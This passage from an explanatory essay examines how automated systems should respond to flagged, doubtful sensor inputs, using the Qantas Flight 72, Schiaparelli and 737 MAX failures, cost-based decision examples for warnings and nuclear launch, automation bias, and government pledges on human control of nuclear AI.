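Once an input is flagged as doubtful, the system still has to act on it, ignore it, wait for more evidence or switch to a safer fallback, and it may have less than a second to decide. Software handled bad data disastrously on an airliner in 2008, on a Mars lander in 2016, and on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. On the 2008 airliner and the lander, the software detected that its data were inconsistent but used the bad data anyway when a timer ran out.

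### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth abruptly pitched nose-down while cruising at 37,000 feet. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report.

The flight computers were acting to prevent a stall. A wing loses lift when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too large, so the computers push the nose down when the measured angle passes a limit. One of the three units supplying that measurement had started to send brief false spikes, probably because its processor was attaching the label for one measurement to the value of another.

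The computers compared the three angles 25 times a second and normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2. If either strayed too far from the middle value of the three, the computers kept using the last good figure for 1.2 seconds. If the disagreement lasted more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. After the 1.2 seconds, they took a fresh average without checking it against the third sensor.

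That was enough for a single spike. On Flight 72, another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out. In the manufacturer's simulation of the event, which ATSB describes, the faulty sensor read 50.6 degrees and the good one 2.3:

(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees

The computers responded with 10 degrees of nose-down elevator. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidestick inputs had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. Each spike lasted less than a second, so the rule for rejecting a faulty unit never applied.

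The middle value of the three would have been about 2.3 degrees, and the aircraft would have flown on. Airbus did not use the middle value because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage, and both can misread when the aircraft slips sideways. On a test flight in December 1991, an earlier version of the program had rejected sensor 1 when it was the only correct one. The 1.2-second memory was part of the fix. Airbus's reviews, simulations and tests did not reveal the new gap, and investigators knew of no other flight affected by it in over 28 million flight hours.

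Eight days after the accident, Airbus told pilots who saw an inertial fault to switch off the faulty unit's air data as well, because the unit in the accident had marked its inertial data as invalid but the false angles as valid. According to ATSB (2011), Airbus then removed the 1.2-second memory from the program and added a test that rejects a sensor whose readings oscillate.

### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars in 2016. Shortly after its parachute opened, the sensor that measured its rotation stayed at its maximum reading for about a second, longer than engineers had expected, according to an ESA statement that Lakdawalla (2016) quotes. From then on, the computer's estimate of the lander's tilt was badly wrong.

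The radar was measuring distance correctly, but along a slanted beam. The computer converted that distance to a height:

height = distance × cos(θ)

Here θ is the computer's estimate of the angle between the beam and straight down. The cosine of any angle between 90 and 180 degrees is negative. For example, a distance of 4,000 m and an estimated angle of 91 degrees give a height of about −70 m, which is below the surface of Mars.

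Before using the radar data, the software checked them by comparing changes in velocity and height. The check failed for more than five seconds, but the program then accepted the data anyway because its designers had reasoned that the lander could not land without radar. The program had no test for an impossible height, and it did not check the tilt, which was the incorrect value.

As a result, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the computer released the parachute early, fired the braking thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and switched on the equipment meant for the surface. The lander was still about 3.7 km up. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* explains that the thrusters were set to stop once an energy figure based on height and speed was low enough, and a negative height estimate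 met that condition at once. Schiaparelli fell for 34 seconds and hit the ground at about 540 km an hour.

ESA's *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Anomaly Inquiry* lists among the root causes how engineers had modeled the parachute's opening and how long the sensor's saturation flag lasted. According to BBC's *Schiaparelli*, the investigators believed that the craft could still have landed safely if other checks had been in place. One obvious check is to reject a negative height, but the program would then have needed another way to decide when to drop the parachute, such as a timer or the last height that had passed its checks.

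### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program, also pushed the nose down at a high angle of attack. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 181 passengers and eight crew (World of Aviation, 2019). Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure, killing 157.

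The aircraft carried two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight computers. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, the computers alternated, and each could access the other's information but was not allowed to use it. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors.

The crew was the remaining check. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* says that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, and did not examine repeated false activations. The Lion Air pilots took longer. The investigators described a chain of events that the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve".

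When the Indonesian report came out, Boeing said it was changing how the sensors fed information to the cockpit and improving manuals and training, according to Arkansas Online (2019). The version of MCAS that American regulators approved in 2020 compares the two sensors, switches off if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle rises too high. Comparing two sensors cannot show which of them is wrong, but that hardly matters here because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, whereas Schiaparelli could not land without its radar.

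### Acting, waiting or declining

Whether to act on a doubtful input depends on how likely the event is and on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the event is real, *W* the cost of acting when it is not, and *M* the cost of missing it when it is. The expected costs are:

- acting: (1 − *p*) × *W*
- not acting: *p* × *M*

Acting is cheaper when *p* is above *W* / (*W* + *M*).

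Suppose an automated siren warns a city of incoming missiles. A false warning does 1 unit of harm, through panic and road accidents, and a missed attack does 20. The siren should sound whenever *p*, the probability that the attack is real, is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. If *p* is 10 percent, the expected harm is 0.9 units if the siren sounds and 2 units if it stays silent, so it should sound even though the warning is probably false.

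Now suppose a second sensor will report in five minutes. It confirms 95 percent of real attacks and 1 percent of false ones. In a real attack, a siren five minutes late costs 4 units, because people have less time to take shelter. The cost of waiting adds up late warnings, missed attacks and false warnings:

0.1 × 0.95 × 4 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.49

| Choice | Second sensor reports in time | Second sensor reports too late |
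|---|---|---|
| Sound the siren now | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Stay silent | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Wait for the second sensor | 0.49 | 2.00 |

Waiting for the second sensor is the best choice if the missile has a long flight. If the missile would land before that sensor reports, waiting is as bad as staying silent, so the siren should sound at once. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the shorter deadline makes the system act on a warning it would otherwise have checked, and such warnings are false nine times out of ten.

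For a nuclear launch, by contrast, firing at a false alarm is the worse error. If it were 1,000 times as harmful as failing to fire before a real attack landed, *p* would have to exceed 99.9 percent to justify launching. A country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate after an attack, which limits what it loses by holding back. In the earlier crisis example, an unsupported warning had odds of only 1 to 2, so if time runs out at those odds, the rule is to decline to launch.

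The calculation above treats *p* as known, but a flag is a reason to doubt it. The Soviet computer that gave its 1983 warning the highest reliability rating might have used a *p* close to 1. It is safer to try the lowest and highest plausible values. If *p* could be anywhere from 20 to 95 percent, the siren should sound and the missiles should stay in their silos at every value in that range. If the range is 1 to 20 percent, whether to sound the siren depends on the true value, so it is worth waiting for a second sensor's reading.

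Airbus had built a similar trade-off into the A330. Above 500 feet, its stall protection acted immediately on a high reading. Below 500 feet, where a needless dive is most dangerous, the reading had to stay high for two seconds. The computers would have rejected the unit before a spike lasted that long, so spikes like those on Flight 72 could not have triggered the protection near the ground.

Contrary to this reasoning, the programs on the A330 and Schiaparelli went back to the suspect data when their timers expired, without any new reason to trust it. The designers did need a time limit, since an old angle-of-attack reading soon becomes wrong and a falling lander cannot wait for long. But when the time is up, a program can switch to a fallback, such as the two good sensors the A330 still had.

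### Reversible steps and how they look from outside

A fallback action is a safer or reversible action to take when the input cannot be trusted. Starting the bombers' engines in June 1980 was a fallback action because the crews could switch them off again.

Such steps are worthwhile even at very low probabilities. If starting the engines costs 1 unit and would save bombers worth 5,000 units in a real attack, it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1 in 5,000. In the calm-period example, the odds of a real attack after a single warning were 1 to 1,000, which is above that threshold. On these invented numbers, Hart and Goldwater were right to call the engine starts prudent.

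The calculation leaves out the opponent, who may see the bombers preparing without knowing why. Suppose each side's alert leads the other to raise its own with probability *r*. The expected number of further alerts is

*r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = *r* / (1 − *r*)

In calm times *r* might be 0.1, which gives about 0.1 further alerts. In a crisis it might be 0.9, which gives 9. The same engine start could therefore be almost harmless one year and very dangerous the next.

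An opponent's reaction to an alert can also be mistaken for evidence of an attack. If Soviet forces had raised their readiness on seeing American bombers start up, American intelligence might have reported it. Blair's account suggests that NORAD counted such reports as confirmation, so the false alarm would have produced evidence that seemed to support it. A program that weighs such reports should discount any that could be a response to its own side's alert.

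Podvig raises a related problem with de-alerting, which means lowering the readiness of nuclear forces so that they cannot launch within minutes. If the other side can see forces stand down, it can also see them return to readiness, and in a crisis both sides may rush to be first. Podvig therefore prefers measures that the other side cannot detect, such as keeping submarines out of range of their targets without disclosing where they patrol. These measures reduce the risk of an accidental launch even though the other side cannot verify them. The same preference makes sense when responding to a doubtful warning. For example, sending crews to their aircraft is presumably harder to notice than having them take off.

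### Handing the decision to a person

A system can also fall back on passing a flagged input to a person, but that person needs time to respond. Boeing allowed pilots three seconds. On Flight 72, the pilots could not control the pitch while the computers were pushing the nose down. Chatham House cites an estimate of 8 to 15 minutes for checks during the Soviet alarm of 1983, while a president facing a submarine-launched missile might have 2.5 minutes or less.

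People may go along with the machine even when they have enough time. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that leaders under stress are vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgment.

Medicine offers some of the clearest measurements. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

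| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. The radiologists could see the X-rays themselves, so access to the raw data was not enough to prevent these errors. The size of the effect could be quite different for officers reading a missile display, who have different training and much more at stake.

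A modest amount of automation bias can ruin a human check. Suppose an officer who judges independently lets through 5 percent of the machine's false warnings. If the officer merely agrees with the machine in half of all cases, the share that gets through is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 52.5 percent

The bias acts as a common-cause failure, because the person repeats the machine's error.

Operators may trust a better machine too much. Podvig argued in 2005 that a catastrophic malfunction could be more dangerous in the American warning system than in the Russian one, because American operators had more confidence in their system and might question it less. Some of that confidence is justified. If a system gives one serious false warning a decade instead of one a year, the odds that any given warning is real are ten times higher. In the calm-period example, though, they rise only from 1 in 1,000 to 1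 in 100.

Frequent false alarms cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from patient monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms it checked, 89 percent were false. The study did not measure how often nurses ignored alarms, but a false-alarm rate that high gave them a reason to. An anomaly detector that raised dozens of false flags a day would give a duty officer the same reason to ignore it.

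The person also needs to know what the system has done to the data. On the A330, the computers could reject a sensor unit for the rest of a flight without displaying a message. The crew of Flight 72 received too many messages, most of them spurious.

Newer software may do more processing of sensor data before officers see it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. It could spare officers many false alarms. But the Norwegian rocket of 1995 matched a Trident missile in speed and altitude, and a filter strict enough to remove its track might also remove a real missile's. An officer who saw only the remaining tracks could not notice the error. The display should at least show what the filter removed, and which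 working sensors should have detected the object but did not.

For Agahi, the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, shows the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. The US military was using AI to help identify targets in that war. That alone does not establish that software chose the school, but a person's approval is only as reliable as the information it is based on.

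### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers the decision itself, but a false warning distorts the information used to make it. Some governments have made a broader commitment that includes "informing" the decision. The table draws on Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

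| Country | Commitment | Explicitly covers informing the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy review of 2022, reaffirmed in May 2026 | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | Joint paper with the United States, 2022 | Yes |
| Pakistan | Endorsed a 2024 international "Blueprint for Action" | Yes |
| China | Statement with the United States, 2024; policy paper, November 2025 | No |
| Russia | National report, 2026, giving human judgment a "decisive role" | No |
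| India | Statement of February 2026 | No |

In section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress made it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

These promises don't specify what the human has to do. Under a Defense Department definition from 2012, an operator is "in the loop" if they must select and authorize a weapon's targets, and "on the loop" if they can only step in to stop the weapon. In those terms, the 737 MAX pilots were on the loop, while the Hawaii officer who sent the false missile alert in 2018 was in the loop, because nothing went out until he clicked "yes".

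The United Nations has tried to make the principle a common standard. The General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will ensure this. Resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

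The United Nations recorded 118 votes for the resolution, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan abstained. The United States, Britain and France rejected a demand that resembles their own stated policy. Russia had already objected in 2024 to putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls the resolution the General Assembly's first attempt to address these risks, and notes that experts fear false or corrupted data could "poison" nuclear decisions.

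The United States and China returned to the subject in 2026. In September, President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 20 November, after the two leaders met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers more than the 2024 statement, which was limited to nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

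The Arms Control Association considers a human in the loop necessary but "insufficient". In its September 2026 editorial, it proposes talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks would fit the decision rule above, since a launch needs far stronger evidence than any flagged input is likely to supply. They would also have to be reliable, and governments may hesitate to install anything that could block a legitimate order.

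The editorial also urges nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. This would help the person in the loop more than another statement about control would. A president who does not plan to launch before the warheads land does not have to decide within 2.5 minutes, and can wait for evidence that no false alarm could produce. The main objection, made by Harold Brown, is that the option of launching on warning helps deter an attack on missile silos.
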